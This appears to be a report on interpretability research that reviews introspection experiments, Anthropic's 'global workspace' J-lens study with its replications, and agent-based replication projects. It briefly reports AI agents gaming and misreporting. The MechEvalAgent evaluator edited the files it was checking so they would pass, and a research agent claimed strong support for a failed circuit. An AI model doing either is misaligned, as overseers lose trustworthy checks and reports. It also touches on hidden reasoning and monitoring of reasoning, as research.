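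Singh and colleagues conclude that detection does not establish that a model monitors its own states. Pearson-Vogel's team replies that a strange prompt also changes the internal states, so the models may have access to those states but be confused about what altered them. Both may be right, because Singh's team requires a representation *about* another representation, which is more than Pearson-Vogel's team claims to have shown.

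The table shows how the result depends on the model and the measure. A dash means that the study did not use the measure or that no comparable figure is available.

| Model and study | Detects and names the concept | Detects an injection | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, Lindsey | About 20% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B, null result at layer 84 | 0 of 400 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B at layer 30, Lederman and Mahowald | 12.9% | 31.7% | – |
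| Gemma 3 27B at a low strength, Macar and colleagues | 4.6% | 10.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | – | – | 0.2 to 0.3%; with the document, 0.8 to 39.9% |

### How to read a failed transfer test

The null result on Llama 3.1 405B has at least four possible explanations, and they predict different things.

If the model lacks the ability, it should fail at every layer and strength, with every prompt and concept, and its internal values should show no sign of detection. Lederman and Mahowald's results contradict this for detection. For naming, a lack of ability is harder to rule out, including in Claude, because steering alone can produce correct names.

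Macar and colleagues found that training strongly affects whether a model can detect injections. They tested successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, which share an architecture. The base model and the version trained on example answers could not tell injections from controls, but the next version, trained on pairs of better and worse answers, could. In Gemma, removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and correct naming from 4.6 to 24.1 per cent, though false alarms also rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. For detection, these results contradict the researcher's stronger suggestion that only Anthropic's training produces the ability, because neither OLMo nor Gemma is an Anthropic model.

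If poor tuning caused the failure, the same model should succeed with other settings. Lederman and Mahowald's peak at layer 30 fits this explanation, and so does the variation between concepts. Gemma detected "trees" in 97 per cent of trials and "monuments" in none, so two concepts are a very small sample. The researcher also ran a compressed copy of Llama with less precise weights. If compression caused the failure, the full-precision model should succeed at the same settings.

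If the studies measured different things, each result should recur under its own grading rules, and grading one set of answers by both sets of rules should reproduce the disagreement. Different methods can easily produce an apparent disagreement, as they did for Qwen2.5-72B. Singh and colleagues found that the model almost never reports an injection, while Pearson-Vogel's team measured 88.6 per cent accuracy with the explanatory document. Without the document, Pearson-Vogel's team measured only 55 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from chance, so the two studies hardly disagree.

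Poor tuning and different measures together explain most of the conflict over Llama 3.1 405B. Injecting Lederman and Mahowald's concepts at layer 30 and grading the answers by Lindsey's rules would test this directly. It would also help to run the null study's code on Gemma 3 27B, where others have already found detection. If the code found no detection on Gemma either, the fault would probably lie in the code or the settings, and the null result on Llama would be weak evidence about that model.

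Only Anthropic can test whether Opus 4.1 would also report an injection after a strange prompt, or say yes when asked about another model. Singh's and Lederman's teams have published the prompts for both controls.

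## The "global workspace" in language models: a borrowed name tested

After "introspective awareness", Anthropic researchers borrowed another term from the study of the mind. In July 2026 they reported that Claude models have a "global workspace", the central idea of an influential theory of human consciousness. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) lists five properties that the term implies and tests each, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other researchers have repeated some of the measurements on open models, with mixed results, and they disagree about whether the name fits.

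### The theory in neuroscience

Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain is a collection of specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly without awareness, each handling a task such as recognising a face or keeping one's balance. In his theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all the processors can read. Someone who consciously sees a red light can name its colour, remember it or brake, because the processors for speech, memory and movement all have access to it. The workspace can hold only a little at a time, so information competes to enter it.

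Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later tied the workspace to neurons with long-range connections. Dehaene and Naccache outline the evidence in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of three commentaries that Anthropic invited. A stimulus too weak to notice causes a local wave of brain activity that soon dies away. A stronger one triggers a sudden response about a quarter of a second later that spreads and sustains itself. They call this response ignition. At the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes triggers ignition and sometimes does not, and intermediate responses are rare.

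Global workspace theory concerns conscious access, meaning that information is available for reasoning, action and report. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model with such access would also have experiences.

### The Jacobian lens

The team started with the easiest property to measure, how readily a model puts something into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), estimates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the model's output at that position and later ones.

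Let h be the stream at some layer and position t, and let z be the stream near the end of the network at position t′. The Jacobian ∂z/∂h is a table of numbers that gives the change in each entry of z for a tiny change in each entry of h. These numbers vary with the text, so the team averaged them over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, and over all pairs of positions in which t′ is the same as t or later:

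J = average of ∂z(t′)/∂h(t)

Each layer has its own J. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by J and then applies the model's usual last step, which turns a stream vector into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones this activation makes the model more likely to say, on average over many contexts. Each token also has a J-lens vector, the direction in h that raises its score.

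The older logit lens leaves out J and treats h as if it were already the final stream. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the two lenses on the open model Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" ranks first with the J-lens in layers 22 to 24 of 34, while "spider" shows up with the logit lens only after layer 26.

### Why the J-space is not a linear subspace

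A model's vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has entries, so one can usually write any activation as a weighted sum of enough J-lens vectors. A "J-space" containing all such sums would be the whole stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and no negative weights.

The J-space is not a linear subspace, though its name led some early readers to assume that the researchers had found a separate subspace within the stream. For example, in a plane with three J-lens vectors, p = (1, 0), q = (0, 1) and r = (−1, −1), the J-space consists of three rays from the origin if only one vector is allowed at a time. It contains p and q but not their sum (1, 1), and it contains p but not −p. A linear subspace that contained p and q would also contain (1, 1) and −p.

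For the activation (3, 1), the nearest point on the three rays is (3, 0), which is its J-space component. The remainder is (0, 1). The component accounts for 3² ÷ (3² + 1²), or 90 per cent, of the squared length. The share is far smaller in Sonnet 4.5. When the team computed concept vectors by the same method as in the earlier injection experiments, the J-space component made up a median of 6 to 7 per cent of their variance. This is not a share of the model's dimensions or its information, as *J-Space* points out for a similar figure.

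The share also depends on the number of vectors allowed, which the team call "somewhat arbitrary". They used 16 for concept vectors and 25 for some other measurements. The main text also rules out negative amounts, but the formula in the appendix allows them, which would turn the three rays into three full lines. Anyone reproducing the percentages has to settle both points first.

### Five properties and the evidence for them

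When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it, it answered "Soccer", and "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens just before the answer. When the team swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in the stream, the model answered "Rugby". This is their evidence for verbal report, and it is the least surprising of the five results because they had chosen the vectors for their effect on what the model says.

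Internal reasoning is a stronger test. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to think of a spider without mentioning it. Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the swaps don't work simply because the "spider" vector contains some of the vector for "8", since both kinds of swap should then take effect at the same depth.

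For both properties, the team also split independently obtained vectors into a J-space component and a remainder, then swapped each separately. In another version, they swapped the remainder while holding the relevant J-space amounts at their original values.

| What the team swapped | Naming an item: new item among the top five answers | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
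| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row is the most informative because it suggests that the remainder's small effect comes mostly through the J-space. The figures in the first column compare the two parts at equal strength, not at the strengths they have in the model, because the team scaled every change to the same size. This scaling enlarges a component with 6 or 7 per cent of the variance nearly fourfold relative to the remainder.

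The third property is directed modulation, the ability to hold something in mind on request. Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and partway through "crookedly" the top word in the J-lens was "orange". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the J-lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Without an instruction, the target words almost never appeared. But telling the model to ignore a concept also made it appear, though less often, and just mentioning a concept could do so almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it. The arithmetic is better evidence of control than the fruit because neither "nine" nor "seven" was in the prompt.

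To test flexible generalisation, the team asked whether different parts of the model could use the same vector. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. Across sixteen types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The team cannot tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or represents them in a way that does not match the vectors for the number words, so a failed swap is not clear evidence against the theory.

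The last property, selectivity, means that routine processing does not need the workspace. The team gave the model eight passages in various languages and swapped the name of the language at the tokens of the question that followed. With "Spanish" swapped for "French", the model said a Spanish passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared about equally often in the J-lens in all these tasks, so its presence did not show whether the model was using it.

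In a broader test of selectivity, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. Removing them over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or factual multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

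### Nanda's replication on Qwen

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, received an early draft and tried parts of the study on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda writes that they replicated the "core claims", but the individual results are uneven:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping an item before the model names it | Weak effect in the expected direction |
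| Holding a concept in mind while copying | Moderate success |
| Multilingual prompts and prompts with typos | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the intermediate concept had a weak effect; swapping the answer worked better |
| Planning a rhyme; arithmetic | Failed |

The result for two-step questions matters most. In Claude, the evidence that the model works through "spider" rests partly on the different effects of swapping the spider and swapping the number of legs. In Qwen, swapping the answer worked better throughout, so a simpler explanation, that swapping the intermediate concept also introduces part of the answer, has not been ruled out for that model. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could manage were too easy because they used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related. He says the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may be due to mistakes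 by his own team or to Qwen being a weaker model. Both explanations are plausible, and harder questions on a stronger open model would test them.

Nanda was persuaded mostly by the evidence from Claude, in particular that the intermediate results of multi-step arithmetic appeared in the right order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens on Opus 4.5 ranked 21 first, then 42 some layers later, and finally 49.

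### Five out of six

*JLence*, a public code repository, lists five of six "headline findings" as reproduced on four smaller models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion. Its code is new, so this is a transfer test with an independent program. But the six findings come from a blog post about the method by Nikolenko and are not the five properties.

| Finding | Outcome | Models with reported results |
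|---|---|---|
| The program computes the lens correctly | Passed | All four |
| "Paris" appears early in a question about the Eiffel Tower | Reproduced | All four |
| One France–China swap changes several answers | Reproduced, but a control failed on two models | Three |
| The J-lens behaves differently in early, middle and late layers | Reproduced | Three |
| Words in the J-lens differ from the model's answers about itself | Reproduced, but "anecdotal" | Three |
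| Selectivity | Not reproduced | Three |

The first item checks only the software, not how models think. The Eiffel Tower question asks for the capital of the country where the tower stands, which is meant to require France as an intermediate step. But the tower is in Paris, so a model could connect the tower to Paris directly, without using France. The test does show that the J-lens can read the answer many layers earlier than the logit lens.

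The control for the France–China swap was a question about Germany, whose answer should not change. The answer stayed the same on the larger Qwen model. On the smaller Qwen model, the probability of "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008, and on the larger Gemma model, "Beijing" became the likely answer for Germany's capital, with a probability of 0.72. On those two models, the swap evidently changed something about European countries in general.

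The most important result in the repository is that the interventions were not selective. Swapping Spanish for French changed the model's answer about the language, as in Claude, but it also made the model continue the passage in French. Removing J-space directions did not selectively damage reasoning either. On the larger Gemma model, it lowered multi-step reasoning scores by 35.6 per cent, while removing random directions lowered them by 31.8 per cent. This test removed the same 40 directions for every input, which treats the J-space as a linear subspace, although it is not one. A version for the Qwen models was closer to the original because it chose the active vectors afresh for each input, and it also found no selective damage to reasoning.

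*JLence* attributes the failure to the size of the models and to Anthropic's more elaborate method of reconstructing the J-space. Size may well be the reason, but the method cannot explain the language result, because the original swap used only ordinary J-lens vectors, without reconstruction. Another possible reason is where the swap was applied. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the language only at the tokens of the question, and a swap that also covers the passage or the continuation could easily push the whole text into French.

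### Does the name fit?

The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that Anthropic loosened the definition until a language model met it. He says the team dropped the requirements a transformer plainly fails, such as separate modules and signals that loop back, and kept those that naturally go with the ability to report something. A lens built from a model's dispositions to speak will find representations that the model can speak about. If the theory identifies consciousness with reportability, its predictions and the evidence for them have the same source, so no experiment could produce evidence against the predictions.

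Hoel also cites the concession by Gurnee and colleagues that the logit lens captures "much of the workspace-like structure". He takes this as confirmation that they are measuring little more than closeness to output. The concession can also support their findings, since a structure that two different tools detect is less likely to be an artefact of either. The J-lens did better than the logit lens on all six sets of prompts on which the team compared them, though only modestly on two-step questions. Hoel's objection counts more against the novelty of the tool than against the findings.

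The charge of circularity is fair for verbal report, but not for selectivity. If J-lens vectors were only dispositions to produce words, replacing "Spanish" with "French" might be expected to affect a Spanish continuation at least as much as an answer about authors. In Claude, it affected the continuation less. The result could have contradicted the theory, and a similar experiment on the smaller models in *JLence* did. Selectivity is thus the property that depends least on how the team built the lens, but it also has the least independent support.

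Researchers also disagree about how cleanly a model's layers divide into blocks. In Sonnet 4.5, the geometry of the J-lens vectors divides the layers into three, which Gurnee and colleagues call sensory, workspace and motor. Hoel points to someone else's plots of many open models, made with Anthropic's code, that lack three clean blocks, though he cautions that they are not an exact replication. Nanda found less distinct blocks in Qwen, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle. Gurnee and colleagues report more gradual transitions in some models and add that sampling only 25 layers makes the transitions look sharper than they are. They also call their boundary between workspace and motor layers "somewhat post-hoc".

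Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, are much more favourable and regard the finding as a landmark in consciousness research. They recognise the limited capacity, the wide influence of the J-lens vectors and the division between deliberate and automatic processing. They also list what is missing: the J-space has no dedicated neurons, a transformer has no self-sustaining activity within a single pass through its layers, and Claude has no body or lasting memory of episodes. In their first draft, they also objected that nobody had shown ignition and that 25 simultaneous concepts were too many for a workspace, since estimates for human working memory are usually three or four.

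Anthropic ran new experiments in response. To test capacity, the team had the model read lists of unrelated words. Only about six of the words appeared in the J-lens at any point, and only one or two in any single layer, so many of the 25 vectors probably describe the same idea. To test ignition, they blended the input vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers the activations followed the blend smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement used whole activations rather than the J-lens, so Hoel's charge of circularity does not apply. But Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier work that found such abrupt boundaries in the middle layers of models, so there are reasons other than a workspace to expect them.

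Much of the disagreement is about how much the name claims. In the remaining commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- **A privileged set.** Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- **A privileged stream.** These representations also belong together, because shared mechanisms control what enters and what effects it has.
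- **A workspace in the theory's sense.** The stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts its contents to all of them.

They find strong evidence for a privileged set and only suggestive evidence for a stream. The J-lens selects vectors with large effects on later layers, so their wide influence could come from the selection rather than from any common machinery. Anthropic's team do not claim the full workspace of the theory, and say they have no evidence of separate modules and do not know how information enters the J-space. Butlin and colleagues still accept the name, but someone who reads only the paper's title will probably take it to mean the strongest of the three claims.

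### Do the measurements replicate?

Reading unspoken concepts with the J-lens works on several open models from two families, and swapping those concepts often changes the models' answers. The evidence that these swaps act on an intermediate step is good for Claude but weak for other models. The only evidence for selectivity comes from Claude, whose weights are private.

Selectivity could be tested better on a larger model. Anthropic has published code for the lens and the prompts for its experiments, and Nanda reports that computing a rough lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model took about an hour on eight H200 chips. Researchers could take a model of that size and swap the language only at the question's tokens. If the model continued in Spanish, the failure on smaller models would probably be due to their size or to the settings. If it switched to French, selectivity might be specific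 to Claude.

### Does "workspace" predict anything more?

Gurnee and colleagues tested one prediction of their own. If a model reasons with the same representations it uses to speak, then training what it says when interrupted should also change its behavior without interruptions. They trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled reflections when interrupted, then tested it without interruptions. Its dishonesty score on a benchmark of fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, but left the untrained model's score at 0.25. The result is striking, but the prediction requires only that speech and reasoning share representations, which the researchers already claim based on the swap experiments. Nanda likewise thinks that various other theories could have suggested the method.

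Researchers have also adapted experiments on people to language models. People can learn to link two stimuli that overlap in time without noticing the link, but when a gap of a second or two separates the stimuli, learning requires awareness. Dehaene and Naccache suggested testing Claude for this difference, and Lindsey, who supervised Anthropic's study, then proposed a version for language models that uses sequences in which the first word determines the last. According to preliminary results, removing the J-space impairs the model when other words come between the two, but not when they are adjacent. In another test, the model had to avoid naming a concept that a passage implied. Removing the concept's vector from the early workspace layers made the model fail about five times as often, although it could still name the concept when asked to. Global workspace theory led the researchers to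 look for these results, which the definition of the J-lens does not imply.

The weak point in the claim that automatic tasks do not need the J-space is the word "automatic". Gurnee and colleagues admit that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest that independence from it could serve as an operational definition of automatic processing. Under that definition, the claim would be true whatever the experiments showed. To make it a prediction, researchers would have to classify the tasks before removing the J-space, for instance by whether people can do them without awareness. If the classification correctly identified the tasks on which performance fell, the name "workspace" would have led to a successful prediction that a neutral name, such as Nanda's "cognitive space", would not.

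## Projects that repeat many studies at once

Most replications described so far test a single famous or disputed finding, so they cannot show how often interpretability results hold up in general. In 2026, several groups began checking many studies at once, and most of them gave much of the work to AI agents.

### Thirty projects and a checklist

*The Story is Not the Science* (Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues, February 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an AI evaluator built on the coding agent Claude Code. MechEvalAgent receives a project's code and data as well as its text, and it runs the code, whereas peer reviewers usually judge a paper by its text. Bai's team tried it on 30 research projects in three groups of ten. In the first group, an AI research agent tested a hypothesis from an established study, such as the explanation of the indirect-object circuit. In the second, an AI agent worked on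 an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The third contained published studies by human researchers, including one on editing facts in language models and one on a chess-playing network.

The evaluator's checklist has 23 pass-or-fail items, though not all of them apply to every project:

| Dimension | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 9 | Do the conclusions match the recorded results? Do the main results have error bars or significance tests? |
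| Reproducibility | 11 | Does each block of code run, without repeating another block? Does a new agent that has not seen the report get results within 5 per cent of the original? |
| Generalisability | 3 | Does the finding hold for at least one example on a new model? |

MechEvalAgent checked each project against the list three times, and a project passed an item only if it passed in all three runs. By this standard, over 90 per cent of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 per cent had at least one coherence failure.

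One of the failures was the circuit score of 0.66 that came out as 0.72 in every repeat evaluation. The score was a correlation from an AI agent's study of how a language model completes acronyms, such as "CEO" for "Chief Executive Officer". The difference is about 9 per cent of the original figure, so the project failed the 5 per cent test. The cause was a line of code that computed the correlation on only the first 20 examples. The agent's report did not mention this, and the evaluator, following the written instructions, used the full dataset.

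The original figure was therefore a correct answer to a different question from the one in the report. The gap may also be no more than chance. If the score is an ordinary correlation across examples, its standard error with 20 examples is about

(1 − 0.72²) ÷ √19 ≈ 0.11,

which is nearly twice the gap of 0.06. An error bar would have warned readers not to rely on the second decimal place. The person who checked this project by hand found nothing wrong with the figure.

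### Why 90 per cent is not a replication rate

AI agents wrote 20 of the 30 projects, and the other ten are too few and not selected randomly enough to represent the published literature. The headline figure therefore doesn't show that nine in ten interpretability papers fail to replicate.

A project also fails as a whole if it fails any single item. Ten of the reproducibility items apply to every project, and the eleventh applies only to those with a demonstration. If a project had an 80 per cent chance of passing each of the ten, independently of the others, it would pass all of them only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

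Some of the items have little to do with whether a finding is true. Code fails if it repeats an earlier block, and on this item the human evaluators agreed with MechEvalAgent for only 30 to 40 per cent of projects. Many of the AI agents' errors were false starts that the agents fixed a few lines later, such as a mismatch in the size of two tables of numbers. The coherence figure has a similar weakness, because one item is enough to produce all of it. All 20 AI-written projects and four of the ten human ones, or 80 per cent of the total, lacked adequate error bars or significance tests.

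Other failures were more serious. In the AI agent's study of the indirect-object task, the circuit kept −4.2 per cent of the model's performance, so it slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent still concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. One human project, a study on erasing concepts from models, had no code for two of its published experiments.

To test the evaluator, three members of Bai's team went through the same checklist by hand, with one person per project. They found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others, some of which a second human reader might have caught. (Averages in an appendix add up to about 137 problems that only the agent found, but they probably include the problems people found too, since the combined total is 87 + 51 = 138.) The team members also rated the agent's reports at over 4.7 out of 5, but they were judging their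 own tool.

The team reports over 80 per cent agreement between the agent and the human evaluators. This is less impressive than the 67 problems out of 87, because if each problem is one failed item out of roughly 600, a tool that passed everything would agree with the humans about 85 per cent of the time. The comparison with weaker versions of the tool, which could not run the code, is more informative. They agreed with the humans only about 45 per cent of the time, mostly because they marked too many projects as failing.

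MechEvalAgent's main attraction is its speed. It usually took under 30 minutes for AI-written projects and about an hour for human-written ones, while people needed 2.2 hours per project on average, and 3.35 hours for the human-written ones. But it needs supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited the files it was supposed to be checking so that they would pass.

### Sixteen claims without the papers

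In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task for a system of the same name, which designs and runs interpretability experiments using a library of 32 standard methods. They gave it the main claims of 16 recent papers on nine topics, including reasoning, emotion and safety, without access to the papers or their code. The system has to design its own experiment to test each claim, so this is neither a re-run nor a reimplementation. A confirmation shows that the claim does not depend on the original design, but a failure may be due to a flaw in the new one.

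Three human experts and two language models scored each attempt. The human experts gave Mechanist 87.2 per cent for its use of data, 83.3 for experimental design, 92.2 for execution and 86.5 for analysis. These scores were about 9 to 13 per cent higher than those of Claude Code and 31 to 38 per cent higher than those of AI Scientist, an earlier automated research system. Mechanist did better partly because it applied the field's methods. For example, in one steering experiment it tuned the strength of the intervention on separate data, while Claude Code used a fixed strength.

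These percentages measure how well the system carried out its experiments, not how many of the 16 claims held up. An attempt whose results contradicted the original paper could still score well if it included a plausible explanation for the difference. Wang, Fang and colleagues don't report how many claims were confirmed, so their study doesn't provide a replication rate either.

### Remembered answers and fallible answer keys

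An AI agent may also "replicate" a finding by recalling the published answer. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using six circuits that human researchers had already explained. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of each circuit and asked it to work out what each part does and group the parts by function. The agent made about 14 tool calls per part, such as patching activations or looking up where a head attends. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to the published ones.

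The agent did fairly well, but so did a version that read one fixed batch of results and could not run experiments. When the team then asked Claude what it knew about the indirect-object circuit, without giving it any data, it listed the heads by number and their functions. GPT-5 also showed signs of knowing the circuit. Claude had not mentioned recognising the task during the experiments, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, so a reader of its reports would probably not have noticed that it knew the circuit. For a different circuit, which tracks what is in each of several boxes, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

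To find out whether the agent used its evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results on the indirect-object task with shuffled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × true result + α × shuffled result

The agent's performance fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7. An agent working purely from memory would do equally well at every α, so this one did depend on the data. Below 0.7, performance barely fell, either because the agent filled the gaps from memory or because enough of the true pattern was still visible. The test does not distinguish between these two explanations.

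Memorisation is also a concern for MechEvalAgent's first group, because it includes the same famous circuit. Bai's team suspect that memorisation explains why their research agent declared strong support for a circuit that had failed. Blocking access to a paper, as the *Mechanist* team did, stops a model from looking up the finding there, but the model may have learned it in training or may find it in later work that cites the paper.

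The published explanations can also be wrong. An earlier study had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently support the label. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent that disagrees with the published label would lose marks here even though it may have described the head more accurately.

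The team therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The size of the change serves as a distance between the heads. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is

s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b),

which is positive if the head is closer to its own group. The human groupings averaged between 0.02 and 0.21 on five circuits, compared with −0.18 to −0.28 for random ones and −0.13 to 0.07 for the agent's. A score of 0.2 is modest, since it means that b is only a quarter larger than a. The test also covers only the grouping. If an agent put the right heads together and described their function wrongly, it would get the same score. The researchers call it a proof of concept.

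### Why shared code hides errors

Re-running published code is usually the easiest check, but it repeats the code's mistakes. In the acronym study, re-running the original program would have computed the correlation on the same 20 examples and returned 0.66. Someone who wrote a new program from the description would have used all the examples and noticed the mismatch.

Researchers who reimplement a study also have to make each decision again, such as which value should replace a deleted activation or whether to average before dividing, and they discover which ones the paper doesn't specify. Miller and colleagues found the many differences between faithfulness tests while writing their own software. Reimplementation is slow and brings little academic credit, which is probably why it is rare. It also cannot correct a flaw in the original study's design, such as the uninformative interventions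 in the group-multiplication dispute.

### Second Look Research

Second Look Research is a new group devoted to replicating AI safety studies. Its first fellowship was one of two programmes at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory in the summer of 2026, according to *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*. The founding plan, *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, favours reimplementation, in which the team writes the experiment from scratch, exactly as the original paper describes it, and then looks for anything odd. Under the plan, the team should also check whether the effect survives a statistical test, occurs in more than one family of models, and was measured against a fair baseline.

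The plan gives five criteria for choosing papers: influence on public debate, the amount of research that depends on the result, cost, recency, and whether the result seems unlikely to replicate. Choosing papers that seem unlikely to replicate is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but it means that the group's failure rate will not be an estimate for the whole field. The group expects most papers to replicate with at most a couple of very minor problems. It also warns that a failed replication is as open to doubt as the original paper, and promises to consult the original researchers and publish their comments where the two sides disagree.

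The group reports that many of its most interesting results came from trying old experiments on newer models. For example, the results of Google's experiments on whether a monitor can rely on a model's written reasoning still held for GPT-5.5. The fellows also repeated studies of whether models can use meaningless filler tokens for extra hidden reasoning and whether they can control their internal states on request. The group had not yet published several other replications when it described its summer work. Only some of this work is interpretability in the sense used here, since much of it concerns what models write rather than what happens inside them.

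Based on this experience, Second Look argues for rerunning important safety studies whenever a major model comes out. Once the group has a working replication, adding a model may take a single command. It estimates a cost of $0 to $5,000 per paper, and planned an autumn trial with one part-time undergraduate. In this report's terms, each rerun is a transfer test, and a series of them could reveal a gradual trend that no single study would.

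There are several objections:

- **Companies may already do this.** They publish safety tests with new models, and they presumably check a technique before adopting it. Second Look replies that the published tests leave out many of the experiments it has in mind, and that outsiders learn nothing from unpublished ones.
- **Important results attract scrutiny anyway.** A commenter on the founding plan asked for a case in which early replication would have saved much effort. The reply named a Redwood Research study on adversarial training, whose own researchers later said that parts of the write-up were misleading. This supports the worry about misleading papers, but does not show how much effort a replication would have saved.
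- **Models may recognise the experiment.** Once a paper is in the training data, a new model may behave differently because it knows the test. Second Look suggests writing private versions of the most important experiments, which would raise the cost.
- **Running the code is not the hard part.** The group found that codebases were often incomplete, private or set up differently from the paper, and that writing up a replication could take longer than programming it.

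Closed weights also limit replication in interpretability. Outsiders can rerun most studies only on open-weight models, which are usually not the newest or most capable.

### Continuous reviewing and claim tracking

A good replication is of little use if nobody can find it. Lan and colleagues describe a comment on the forum LessWrong in which a researcher retested the indirect-object circuit with causal scrubbing, a method that replaces activations with others that the explanation treats as equivalent. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original effect, but someone who reads only the published paper on the circuit will not learn this.

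One proposal is "continuous reviewing", in which researchers keep adding to the record of a study after peer review. A shared platform would hold replications, negative results, partial results and criticisms, with links to the code. Reviewers could comment on a single chart instead of the whole paper, and users would debate guidelines for good experiments and revise them as evidence came in. To make this worth people's time, the platform would credit small contributions and let users build a public portfolio of reviews.

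The proposal also includes a tool that records which claims depend on which others. Suppose a paper explains a circuit in Pythia-160M partly by the "previous-token head" described above. While a citation would link only the two papers, the tool would link the explanation to the measurement behind that label. If researchers later rejected the label, the tool would mark the explanation as doubtful and alert the people who follow it. Lan's team suggest that AI agents could trace these links and estimate how likely each claim is to be true, with people making the final judgement.

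Fixed standards might hold back a young field, so Lan's team say that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that passing them should not count as proof of quality. Some may object that a method proves itself by working in practice. The team reply that someone still has to define "working", for instance by choosing the tests that show whether steering succeeds. They admit that they have not yet gathered users for the platform, and without users it would be an empty archive. Claim tracking also depends on consistent terms. If two papers use "feature" in different senses, linking their claims may cast doubt on a result that the new evidence does not affect.

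### Which findings should carry over

Projects like Second Look's would be easier to interpret if researchers could say in advance which findings ought to appear in a new model. Sean Trott proposes a framework for this in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Two models can have the "same" mechanism in at least five respects:

| Respect | What the models share |
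|---|---|
| Functional | A part that does the same job |
| Developmental | The part appears at a similar point in training |
| Positional | It is in a similar layer |
| Relational | It interacts with other parts in the same way |
| Configurational | It occupies a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

Trott tested two of these, the developmental and the positional, on "1-back" heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. He used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each size. At 16 points in training, he calculated the average share of each head's attention that went to the previous token in sentences from ten English stories.

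In all four model sizes, 1-back heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, and a single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the strongest head's score. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more sharply. The heads' position was much less regular than their timing. In the smallest model, for instance, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

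This is a favourable case, as Trott acknowledges. The heads are simple, all the models learned from the same data, and he measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. His results also depend partly on the definition. With another measure, which compared attention to the previous token with attention to the current one, the findings on timing stayed the same but those on position changed.

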